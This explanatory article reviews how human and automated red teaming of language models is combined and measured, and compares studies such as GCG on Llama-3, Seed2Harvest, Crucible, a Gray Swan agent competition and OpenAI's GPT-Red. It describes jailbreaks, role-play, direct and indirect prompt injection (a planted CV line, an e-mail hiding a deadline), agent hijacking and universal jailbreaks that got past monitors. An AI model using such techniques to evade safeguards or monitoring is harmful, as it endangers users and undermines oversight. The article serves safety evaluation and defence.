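# Combining human and automated red teaming of AI models, and comparing the results across studies

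## What is a red-team test, and what result does it give?

Red teaming means attacking a system to find out where it fails. The term comes from United States military simulations of the 1960s, during the Cold War, in which a "red team" played the adversary and a "blue team" defended. In *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024) trace the practice from there into computer security, airport security and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). In AI, the target is usually a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Such a model can answer questions, write code or, when a developer connects it to tools, act on a user's behalf as an "agent". Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, and many also add filters. A red team tries to get a forbidden answer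 or an unauthorised action despite these safeguards.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), defines red teaming as a structured testing effort, often with adversarial methods, to find flaws in an AI system. In a red-team test, unlike an ordinary exam, a person or program tries to make the system fail. According to *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, people often use the term for all kinds of AI testing, though red teaming is only one phase of that testing.

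### A test from start to finish

A small experiment by Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, has all the usual parts of a red-team test. The *target system* is the model under attack, together with its settings and any safeguards around it. One of the models they attacked was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta released in 2024. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) lists settings that include the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the maximum length of an answer and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Settings are part of the target system, so the same model with a different system prompt is a different target.

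The next part of the test is a list of *goals*, each of which is one harmful outcome that the attacker is trying to produce. Wan and colleagues used all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench as goals. This public collection includes requests for weapon-making instructions and for fake news.

For the attack itself they used GCG, a method from 2023 in which a program searches for a string of characters that, attached to a request, makes the model more likely to comply. One attack sent to the target system, with the response that comes back, is an *attempt*. With one attempt for each goal, GCG drew 520 responses from Llama-3. (The whole experiment, with two attacks and two models, produced 2,080.)

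Somebody then has to decide which of the 520 count as successes. That is the *judge*, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model. Here the first author read all 520 under a written guideline and counted 26 successes. Dividing 26 by 520 gives an *attack success rate* (ASR) of 5.0%. In symbols, if the judge J returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure on response Rᵢ to goal Pᵢ, then over n goals with one attempt each

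ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(Rᵢ, Pᵢ).

The result depends on how the judge, J, decides what counts as a success. Wan and colleagues give the example of a model that, when asked for fake news, writes a headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and notes that it is false. A judge that only checks for refusal phrases finds none and records a successful attack, but a human reader may well decide that the response is harmless.

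A tester who meets a refusal, rephrases and tries again is running a *campaign*, a series of attempts in which the tester learns from earlier ones. With several attempts per goal, the ASR may be a share of attempts or a share of goals. ASR@K is the share of goals that the attacker reached at least once within K attempts, and ASR@1 is the single-attempt rate. The *attack budget* limits the attempts, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), time, people or money that the attacker may use. It is part of the *threat model*, a description of what the attacker wants, knows, controls and can use. GCG requires access to the model's internal numbers. Anyone can download those for Llama-3, but an outsider attacking a closed commercial model cannot, so the 5.0% applies to an attacker with unusually good access.

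The experiment was *automated red teaming* because a program devised the attacks. In *human red teaming*, people devise them, with or without tools. Both terms describe only how the attacks are devised, not how the results are judged. A person judged the results in this experiment, but in many studies people devise the attacks and a program judges the results.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

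Most red-team tests of language models use one of two families of attack. A *jailbreak* gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. As a harmless example, suppose a model trained to be polite refuses to insult the user. The user then asks it to write lines for a rude pirate in a play, and gets the insult as dialogue. NIST's catalogue of techniques includes this kind of role-play and attributes it to a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its safety training. Other jailbreaks put the request into a code or a less common language, which the model can read but its safety training may never have covered.

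*Prompt injection* exploits a different weakness. Developers typically put instructions and untrusted text into a single prompt and rely on the model to follow the instructions and only process the text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C points out that a language model has no internal boundary between the two. The model predicts the next token from all the text so far, so it can treat a sentence anywhere in that text as an instruction.

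In *direct* prompt injection, the user's own message contains the injected instruction. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) reports an early example from Riley Goodside. GPT-3's standing instruction was to translate a text from English into French. The text contained an instruction to ignore this and give a silly phrase as the translation, and GPT-3 printed that phrase.

In *indirect* prompt injection, a third party puts instructions in material that the model will read later, such as a web page or an e-mail. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to check whether each CV meets a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it for interview, and the model may do so. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) described this attack early on and demonstrated it on working products such as Bing Chat.

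Willison (2024) complains that people keep writing "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. This confusion is a serious problem for anyone counting successful attacks. A jailbreaker is a user who wants an answer that the developer forbids. In the doctored CV example of prompt injection, the candidate never touches the system, the recruiter is the victim, and approving a CV is not forbidden in itself. Tests of the two attacks count different events under different threat models, so a low success rate on one is no reason to expect a low rate on the other.

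### Finding a failure and measuring how often it happens

A red team can use its attempts to find an example of a failure or to estimate how often failures occur. The first use is older. Chouldechova and colleagues say that red teaming has traditionally provided qualitative information about a system's weaknesses, and that people increasingly use it to obtain numbers, mostly attack success rates (ASRs). Verma and colleagues compare ordinary evaluation to running existing software tests, and red teaming to discovering bugs and writing new tests for them.

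One successful attack is enough to show that a model can fail, provided that the success is genuine and somebody can reproduce it. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compares two hypotheses: that the model can produce some harmful output under at least one attack, and that it cannot under any. If the test procedure reports a false success with probability ε, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 1/ε, or by 100 when ε is 0.01. A *clean result*, in which the judge counted no attempt as successful, barely changes those odds when the failure is rare, because a run of refusals is then almost as likely under either hypothesis.

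A tester looking for failures may also follow hunches, abandon an unproductive approach and use the whole budget on one weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this freedom to adapt to the system as a key advantage over benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on the work of Microsoft's AI red team, adds that a benchmark can only measure harms someone has already thought of.

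The same freedom makes a tester's success rate a poor measure of how often the model fails in general. If a tester succeeds 40 times out of 50 by repeatedly exploiting one weakness, the 80% applies only to that weakness. Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* warns against treating specific examples as a metric for how pervasive a harm is.

A measurement therefore requires more than a successful attack. Kaur lists three requirements: enough trials to tell signal from noise, test inputs that represent real use, and a result that also holds for inputs outside the test. The 5.0% figure for Llama-3 illustrates all three.

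Sampling noise is the easiest to deal with. If 26 of 520 attempts succeed, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for the success rate is roughly 3.4% to 7.2%, and a longer list of goals would narrow it.

Representativeness is harder to achieve. At least 14 of the 26 successes were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or reviews. A list with fewer of these requests would probably have given a lower rate for the same model and attack, and AdvBench's mixture is not a sample of what real attackers ask for. The rate would also be the same whether those 14 successes came from 14 separate weaknesses or from one *failure mode* (a distinct kind of failure) that occurred 14 times. As for the third requirement, AdvBench is public, so a developer could train a model to refuse its 520 requests without making the model much safer against other harmful requests.

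So a success rate depends on the whole test setup, not just the model. Kaur lists the model, the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling method, and notes that changing any of the last four can change the rate even when the model stays the same. Tests with human testers have more to hold constant, because the team's make-up and instructions are among the factors that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says significantly influence the outcome.

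### Two exercises from 2022

Both kinds of red teaming reached a large scale with language models in 2022. For human red teaming, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had 324 crowdworkers attack Anthropic's models. They collected 38,961 attacks, more than earlier exercises, one of which had collected about 5,000 conversations. Each worker held a short conversation with an AI assistant and tried to make it behave badly. After every turn the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful, so each attempt had twice as many chances to expose a failure. Afterwards the workers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and by these ratings they succeeded about 35% of the time. When three other people re-rated a sample of 1,000 transcripts, agreement on what counted as a success was "poor to fair", in the researchers' words.

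In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) built an automated pipeline with three parts. A language model called the generator writes test questions. The target model answers them, and a classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise offensive language, marks the answers that fail. Earlier projects had used language models to help crowdworkers write attacks, or had trained a generator on some 50,000 handwritten examples, but Perez and colleagues needed no handwritten attacks. In the simplest version, they gave the generator the opening of a list of questions to ask someone and let it continue, until they had half a million different questions. The target, a chatbot built on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher model, gave offensive replies to 18,444 of them, or 3.7%.

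When Perez and colleagues trained the generator with a reward for every offensive reply, the most aggressive version succeeded more than 40% of the time, over ten times the earlier rate. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because the generator had found one theme that worked (what would you do if you were invisible?) and kept to it. The researchers wanted diverse questions because different questions expose different failure modes. They were concerned with *coverage*, which is how much of the relevant range of harms, attack techniques, settings and users a test has reached. The success rate rose while the questions became much less varied, so it should not be used as a measure of coverage.

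Perez and colleagues meant their method to complement manual testing, and most serious evaluations now use both people and programs. That leaves three problems, all visible in the two exercises. The first is how to combine the testers, including which should go first, what one should pass to the other, and how to add up findings that partly overlap.

The second is how to compare the numbers. The crowdworkers' 35% is about nine times the generator's 3.7%, but these figures don't separate the attackers' skill from the other differences between the tests. The targets were different, and the crowdworkers had several turns, chose between two replies, and rated their own attacks. The generator's questions were not written to provoke, and a classifier marked a single answer to each.

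The third is how to judge what a test has missed. Ganguli and colleagues call their data incomplete and describe the space of possible harms as "unknown and unbounded". Their models were trained partly on computer code, yet they observed no attempts to obtain harmful code among the 38,961 attacks. The dataset also lacked attacks that asked a model to play a malevolent character, although these had worked well in the researchers' own informal tests.

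## How are human and automated tests combined?

Either a person or a program can choose the goals of a red-team test, write the attacks, vary them, judge the responses and work out what the failures have in common. In the simplest combination, people write a starting set of attacks and a program generates many more from it, as Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. In other projects, people discover a new kind of failure and a program measures how common it is, or people attack with the help of automated tools, or a program searches for failures and people check what it finds. One project can use several of these arrangements. Companies often keep their exercises confidential, as *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) points out, so outsiders see only some of this work, and many of the published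 accounts come from the companies themselves.

### People write the attacks and a program varies them

Researchers at Google DeepMind, Harvard and two other universities developed Seed2Harvest to test models that turn text into images. They focused on prompts that look innocent but lead to an unsafe or biased picture. For example, an image model given the prompt "Friday prayers" drew only Muslims, although other faiths also hold services on Fridays.

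Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *From Seed to Harvest*. They started from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge in which people submitted prompts of this kind and described the trick behind each one. They chose 1,000 of its 3,748 distinct prompts as seeds, 250 each for bias, hate, sexual content and violence. They also sorted the participants' tricks into seven strategies, including vagueness (as in "Friday prayers"), negation (which works because image models often ignore words like "without") and swapping one country or city for another.

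Four language models then received each seed with one strategy at a time, and each wrote five variants. A clustering program picked four variants with different meanings from the resulting 20. Seven strategies would have made 28 new prompts per seed, or 28,000 in all, but the language models refused to vary some of the most sensitive seeds, which left 27,650. The expansion took about 12 hours of computing time, whereas collecting the original prompts had taken months.

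Five image models generated an image for every prompt, and three classifiers evaluated the images. The researchers ran the same classifiers on images from the original human-written prompts and from two smaller automated sets, one made without the strategies and one without the seeds. The success rates below are the share of images that each classifier flagged as unsafe.

| Prompts | NudeNet | Stable Diffusion filter | Q16 | Different places named |
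|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written originals | 41% | 15% | 18% | 58 |
| Automated, from seeds only | 40% | 3% | 17% | 186 |
| Automated, from strategies only | 51% | 2% | 12% | 130 |
| Seed2Harvest (seeds and strategies) | 31% | 36% | 12% | 535 |

Seed2Harvest's average success rate over the three classifiers was close to the human one (26% against 25%), and Quaye and colleagues describe the rates as comparable, but Seed2Harvest scored lower on two classifiers and more than twice as high on the third. The comparison is also uneven, because the human figures cover only images that participants chose to submit, while the Seed2Harvest figures cover every image the models generated. A bigger problem is that NudeNet and the Stable Diffusion filter both detect nudity or sexual content. The filter flagged 41% of images from bias seeds and 40% from sexual seeds, so it can hardly be measuring bias.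 The success rates are therefore weak evidence that the method finds more failures like the one with "Friday prayers".

The gain in variety is more convincing, though the count of places overstates it, because the Seed2Harvest set is more than 25 times as large as the others and one of its seven strategies is to swap one place for another. Shannon entropy, which also reflects how evenly the prompts mention each place, rose from 5.28 to 7.48 bits. That is equivalent to going from about 39 equally common places to about 179, a 4.6-fold increase, compared with 9.2-fold for the count of places. *Bridging the Scale Gap* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, June 2026) reports that, for seeds from three datasets, geographic and demographic coverage grew about twentyfold on average, while the attacks stayed about as effective as the human-written ones.

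All seven strategies came from people, and nothing in the procedure would lead the language models to a trick that the Nibbler participants hadn't thought of. Quaye and colleagues also warn that with a narrow set of seeds, the program may repeat or amplify existing biases instead of finding new weaknesses.

### People find a failure and a program measures it

OpenAI has used outside testers since it launched the image model DALL-E 2 in 2022, partly to find failures for which no test exists yet. Ahmad and colleagues describe a four-step procedure.

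OpenAI's staff first list the areas of risk to test, ideally with a question or hypothesis for each, and then recruit outside testers with relevant experience. They gave priority to areas such as the natural sciences and cybersecurity for GPT-4, while experience with misinformation and with bias in images mattered more for DALL-E 3. The outside testers can add to the list once they start.

The next decision is which version of the model to give the testers. A version without safeguards shows what the model itself can do, but it is harder to use and differs from what the public will get. Versions with some or all of the planned safeguards let testers probe refusals and filters, but may lack the monitoring and enforcement that protect the released product. The released product has all of these protections, but ordinary users can already encounter any failure the testers find in it. A finding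 from an earlier version may also be out of date by release if OpenAI has changed the model or its safeguards.

Testers then receive instructions, an interface and a form for recording their findings. The instructions are open-ended when OpenAI wants to discover new risks, and more specific when it wants to examine known ones. Testers can send many prompts by script through a programming interface, or use the ordinary product to see what a user would see. For each finding, they typically record the prompt, the response, the category of harm, a risk level and their reasons for choosing it.

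After the campaign, OpenAI's staff decide which findings violate an existing policy and whether any of the others call for a new one. They turn some of the findings into automated tests, which they can rerun cheaply on later versions. With DALL-E 3, for example, outside testers found gaps involving misleading images, sexually explicit content and self-harm, and OpenAI had GPT-4 generate more prompts based on theirs. A language model writes the requests that DALL-E 3 receives. Before any image was generated, a GPT-4 classifier checked whether the language model had refused each forbidden prompt or rewritten it sufficiently.

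Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can talk, noticed that it sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered. OpenAI then built a test that detects when the model departs from its preset voices.

Ahmad and colleagues explain how these tests were developed but don't report how often the models failed them. If GPT-4 stayed close to the testers' wording, even a low failure rate on the DALL-E 3 test might mean only that OpenAI had fixed the problem for those wordings.

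### People attack with automated tools at hand

In 2025, two government bodies attacked OpenAI's systems by agreement with the company. One was Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the other was its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes both collaborations.

CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and uses websites on a user's behalf. Its team got early access to learn how the system worked and later attacked the released version. The team used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find two security vulnerabilities, which at first seemed useless because of OpenAI's other protections. The team got past those protections by combining the vulnerabilities with an attack that hijacked the agent. An attacker could have used the complete attack to control the computer the agent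 was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time, but it took experts considerable work to develop, so this rate doesn't indicate how often other attackers would succeed. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day of the report.

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that summer. Its team looked for universal jailbreaks, which work for many different forbidden requests. The team would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen the safeguards, and the team would attack again. This produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Using both manual and automated attacks, UK AISI found some universal jailbreaks that worked against OpenAI's monitoring systems. OpenAI then used these jailbreaks as a repeatable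 test set to measure and improve its monitors. OpenAI doesn't say how many jailbreaks came from each method, so we can't tell from its account which contributed more.

The testers also had advantages that an ordinary attacker would not. They could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models and switch off individual safeguards, and OpenAI had disabled its system for banning accounts. Towards the end of testing, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, which would probably have got an outsider banned.

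The tools can be much simpler than this. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed a tester who needed large amounts of misinformation to test a model but found little of good quality on the web. He had ChatGPT write many versions of each piece, and his whole team adopted the method.

### A program attacks and people check the results

When a program runs thousands of attacks, people can read only some of the responses. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, a study with 22,500 automated attacks, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) had a model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judge the responses, and they read a selection themselves. They did so partly because a success rate counts mild and grave failures alike. The selection included accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm, and the researchers warn that reviewing automated attacks exposes people to much the same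 material as writing attacks by hand.

People also influence an automated search before it begins, by writing its instructions. In a study mainly about these instructions, Feffer and colleagues first reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. Human testers typically get a statement of the goal, sometimes with suggested topics or strategies, and often rules about what not to do. Instructions for an attacking model usually open by giving it a role, such as an expert red-teaming assistant. They often add that no ethical limits apply, and they specify the output format. Feedback also differs. Human attacks are mostly judged afterward, in a separate step, while many programs receive a score after each attempt and use it to write the next one. So when a human test and an automated test of the same model disagree, different instructions may be one reason.

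To measure how much instructions matter, the researchers took the instructions from five real exercises with human testers, run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and UK AISI. A model rewrote each of them for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets of instructions. A small open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them with PAIR, a method in which the attacking model keeps revising an attack in the light of the target's answers. With five target models this makes 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable responses. An attack counted as successful if the judge scored the response at least 6 out of 10. The success rates are shares of these responses:

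| Kind of harm | Broad harm named | Narrower harm named | Narrower harm plus a specific example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

More detailed instructions lowered the success rate for two kinds of harm but not for the third. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, the rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% to 5.1% when the instructions named loss of life. The researchers think naming a grave harm triggers refusals that vaguer requests avoid. But the harm requested also changes with the level of detail. Under "autonomy", the broad harm is a loss of control over one's own decisions, and the narrower one is copyright infringement. A model may refuse one more often than the other, whatever the level of detail.

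The success rate also varied with other features of the instructions. It was 21.7% when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. It was 15.1% when they defined the harm and 18.7% when they did not. Short and long instructions both did better than medium-length ones. This evidence is weaker because the examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so anything else that set those texts apart could explain the differences.

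In the researchers' statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and a typical change of target model shifted them by a factor of about 1.31. The choice of harm therefore mattered nearly as much as the choice of target, although the whole statistical model explained only about 10% of the variation in outcomes. The main patterns also appeared when a commercial frontier model served as attacker or target.

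Feffer and colleagues measured the effect only in a model, without human testers. A similar effect on people is plausible, since psychologists have long known that people respond differently to the same problem when its wording changes. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions, or at least describing them, along with the success rate.

### How much should a program do?

The main arguments for automation are cost and scale. Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, an essay otherwise critical of automation. A program can also repeat the same test whenever the target changes. Ahmad and colleagues warn that the findings of a human campaign, which captures the risks at one moment, may no longer apply after an update.

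Another argument for automation is that it spares people from harmful material. Most of the testers Ren and colleagues interviewed had no formal psychological support from their employers. At one company, managers gradually moved the testing of pornographic content to women after men who disliked the work had left or changed jobs. Automation can take over some of this work, but somebody still has to review its results. One tester also pointed out that people must label harmful content before anyone can train a program to recognise it.

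Zhang and colleagues object that a drive for efficiency can erode testers' skills and their say in how the work is done, and that standard attacks miss risks that depend on a particular community or setting. Their evidence comes from content moderation on social media. Platforms automated it to handle more posts at lower cost, and moderators then had to work faster without more support. The automated systems removed pictures of women breastfeeding and missed hate speech during the crisis in Myanmar. The analogy is a good warning about automated judging, where similar mistakes would distort the results. It is less convincing for automated attacking, because an attack program, unlike a moderation system, can fail thousands of times and still be useful if it finds one serious weakness.

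Many testers seem to want automation but distrust the tools they have tried. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China, two in a pilot round. Of the other 15, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on them. They called the tools inaccurate, weak or unsuited to their needs, and one said that recognising some harmful content takes human understanding. The sample was small and young, and more than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming. One participant suggested that experts from different fields should supply seeds and principles for automated tools to build on, which is roughly how Seed2Harvest works.

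Their complaints about quality had some basis. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that didn't work. Newer tools have made some progress. In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) had an existing attack program rewrite prompts from the viewpoint of a particular person, such as a political strategist or a yoga instructor. The share of successful attacks rose from 11% to between 13% and 28%, depending on the persona. The "historical revisionist" persona had the highest success rate, but its prompts were less varied in wording. When the program invented an expert persona to suit each prompt, it reached 23% without losing variety. GPT-4o was the attacker, target and judge throughout, so these rates may not hold for other models.

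A follow-up, *PersonaTeaming* (2026), turned the method into a tool that people can steer. In a study with 11 industry practitioners, working with the automated attacker made their red teaming more effective overall. This is encouraging for tools that leave people in control, but 11 people are too few to show whether the wider distrust has faded. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) goes further by dividing an audit into activities for AI alone, activities AI assists with, and activities reserved for people.

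Models that have learned to refuse harmful requests may also refuse to write attacks, and this limitation has persisted, particularly for the most dangerous subjects. Quaye and colleagues encountered it with sensitive seeds, and Feffer and colleagues had to switch off their attacker's reasoning mode because it led to refusals. In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dheekonda, who worked on an agent that plans and runs whole tests, says that highly aligned frontier models refused to produce attacks on subjects such as self-harm and chemical or biological weapons. His team therefore used Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5 as both attacker and judge. Nobody had yet formally compared the agent with expert human testers.

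## Do people or automated attackers find more failures?

Three studies compare human and automated attackers on the same tasks, and their results disagree. On a public practice site, users who automated their attacks succeeded more often than users who typed them by hand. In a 2025 competition, people broke every scenario, while an automated search broke about two thirds of them. In 2026, a model that OpenAI had trained to attack other models succeeded far more often than people. Some of the disagreement reflects real differences between the attackers, but much of it comes from what each study counted and what it allowed each side to do.

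### Users who chose their own method

In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed activity on Crucible, a free site run by their company, Dreadnode, where people practise attacking AI systems. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges. In a typical challenge, the user had to get a model to reveal a secret string in its system prompt. In some harder challenges, the model had access to a database or could run commands on a computer. Users could type their attacks into a chat window or send them from a program, and the site supplied sample code for automating them.

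Mulla and colleagues counted pairs of one user and one challenge. A pair was a success if the user solved the challenge, however many attempts it took. Users succeeded in 69.5% of the pairs in which they used any automation and in 47.6% of the others. Only 347 of about 6,600 pairs involved automation. Users succeeded in 76.9% of the 160 pairs in which they relied on automation alone, and in 63.1% of the 187 hybrid pairs, in which they also attacked by hand.

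A user who solves a challenge by hand has little reason to write a program for it, so many hybrids were probably cases in which someone had already tried by hand and failed. The lower rate for hybrids therefore doesn't mean that human involvement made the attacks worse. For the same reason, the figures can't support the researchers' recommendation to let people devise a strategy and have programs carry it out. That may well be good advice, but the study didn't test it.

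The study's main weakness is that users chose their own method. Someone who writes a program to solve a puzzle is likely to be more skilled and determined than the average user. Many users weren't very committed. The median user made 18 attempts in total, and 41.1% never solved anything. Most of these casual users were probably in the manual group.

The gap is not due to people automating easier challenges. At the manual success rate for each challenge, the mix that people automated would have an overall success rate of about 48%, almost the same as the manual group's actual 47.6%.

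The labels are also a problem, because the researchers had to infer from users' behaviour who had automated their attacks. They labelled a session as automated if it contained more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, and as manual if it contained 10 or fewer. A trained classifier and two language models sorted the less obvious cases. The labels therefore partly measure persistence. The manual group includes users who gave up after five attempts, which lowers its success rate, and users who succeeded on the fifth, which raises it. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

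Manual solves took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones. Mulla and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, since people are unlikely to automate a puzzle they can solve by hand in a few minutes. Two of their examples show how the approaches differ. One user extracted a secret in 12 attempts by disguising the request as a riddle. In a database challenge, a program succeeded on its 614th attempt, and few people would have kept trying that long.

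Crucible confirmed each solve with a cryptographically signed token, so errors in judging success matter less here than in most studies. A bigger limitation is that many of the challenges used GPT-3.5 Turbo or Mixtral 8x7B, which are much weaker than current models, so the success rates probably don't apply to newer systems.

### A crowd against a single search

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues suspected that those developers had tested only against fixed or weak attacks, so they used attackers who could adapt to each defence. They held an online competition with cash prizes and more than 500 participants, and built several automated attacks, including a search program.

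The competition and the search both used AgentDojo, a benchmark for indirect prompt injection against agents that do everyday tasks, such as handling messages or travel plans. They shared 29 scenarios, each combining a task for the agent, a harmful action for the attacker to trigger, a target model and a defence.

The search program kept a pool of earlier attacks. In each round, it gave a selection of them to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote eight new versions. The program tried each version on the target, and another language model scored the result from 1 to 10, so attacks that nearly worked ranked above those that failed completely. The program kept the best attacks of various lengths and types for the next round, to avoid narrowing the search to one idea too early. It could send up to 800 queries per scenario.

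Together, the human participants broke all 29 scenarios (100%), with at least one person succeeding on each. The automated search broke 20 (69%).

The comparison favored the human attackers. Up to about 500 people attempted each scenario, and the researchers counted a human success if any one of them succeeded. The search had one run per scenario, with no restarts. If 300 people attack a scenario independently and each has a 1% chance of breaking it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A large crowd can therefore reach a success rate close to 100% even if most of its members fail. Nasr and colleagues note that the search's results varied a lot from run to run, and that it would therefore probably have done much better with several independent runs.

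The same problem affects their finding that people needed fewer queries than the search. The query limit appears to apply to each participant separately. If so, a limit of 50 queries would allow 400 participants up to 20,000 attempts in total, but the search only 50.

Comparing the search with individuals is fairer. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them reached 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than it. With so few people, and with the best one picked out afterwards, the result is roughly a draw between the search and a committed individual. The effort still wasn't equal, because people spent more time on some scenarios than on others.

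Other differences favoured the search. Participants didn't know which defence they faced, or whether there was one. When the defence was a filter that detects attacks, the search received the filter's confidence score after each attempt and could use it to improve the next one.

The competition showed that all nine scenarios the automated search failed to break were breakable. Although the match was uneven, this finding doesn't depend on how many people took part. A developer who had relied on that single automated run would have wrongly concluded that those scenarios were safe.

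A later study, *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026), had a smaller but better-defined human team. It tested a defence that turns untrusted text into an image before the model reads it, since models are less likely to obey instructions in images. Seven paid experts spent 144 hours attacking four models, at a cost of about $20,000, and two automated attackers worked on the same benchmark. Knowing the human time and money spent is a clear improvement on an open competition. But the researchers wanted to test the defence against every attack they could find, so their main results pool the successes of the human team and both automated attackers. With the pooled attacks, the success rate on GPT-5.4 mini was 83.3% without the defence and 31.0% with it. These figures help to judge the defence but can't show which attacker was better.

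### A competition with only human attackers

The largest set of human attacks on agents comes from a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes, run by the security company Gray Swan with help from several AI developers, UK AISI and CAISI. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The competition had no automated attackers, but OpenAI later used its scenarios to compare people with GPT-Red.

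Participants had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep the user from noticing. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent e-mails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing e-mail and has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit that message from its summary. A program usually checked whether the harmful action had happened, and a language model usually judged whether the final response revealed the attack.

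The participants had more information than most real attackers. They could read the whole conversation up to the point where their text would appear, and they knew which action they had to trigger. They could also revise an attack after reading the agent's response and try again, asking for an official judgement only when they thought it had worked. But the organisers hid the models' names from them.

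The success rate can be calculated in several ways under this procedure. Participants submitted 67,634 of their attempts for judgement. They succeeded in 12.8% of these submissions, which is 3.2% of all attempts. Dziemian and colleagues base their main results on all attempts, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of scenarios in which participants succeeded at least once is much higher, at 35% (13 of 37) for Claude Opus 4.5 and 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

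The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the attempts and a similar share of the successes. Many successes were also variations on the same idea. In a selection of 2,679 successful attacks, one participant had submitted 63 nearly identical ones telling the agent it was in a simulation. These worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. The 8,648 successes therefore represent far fewer separate discoveries.

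The competition tested each attack only once. When the researchers reran the selected attacks against the models those attacks had originally broken, many failed, although at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. Some of the recorded successes therefore depended partly on chance, because a model's output can vary from one run to the next.

### GPT-Red and the competition's scenarios

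GPT-Red is a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI trained to attack other models. It trained alongside a group of different defending models on many scenarios (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). GPT-Red earned a reward when it found a valid attack, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of strategies, and training against several different defenders discouraged this.

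OpenAI built an internal copy of the competition by Dziemian and colleagues, with GPT-5.1 as the target. In its announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

It's unclear what the 13% measures. It can't be the share of the competition's scenarios in which at least one participant broke GPT-5.1, because that share was at least 35%. The selection of successful attacks includes 109 against GPT-5.1, with at most nine from any one scenario, so participants must have broken the model in at least 13 scenarios out of at most 37. The 13% also can't be the share of all human attempts that succeeded, because that rate was no higher than 8.5% for any model.

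Wallace and colleagues describe the measure as an average attack success rate. They started from cases that each contained an attack written by a person, removed the attack and had a model write a new one. The 13% is therefore most likely the share of individual human attacks that worked. If so, their comparison favors the automated attacker, because it sets the average human attack against the final attack that GPT-Red chose after testing its ideas on the target. Nasr and colleagues instead gave people the advantage by comparing the best result from a large crowd with one run of a program.

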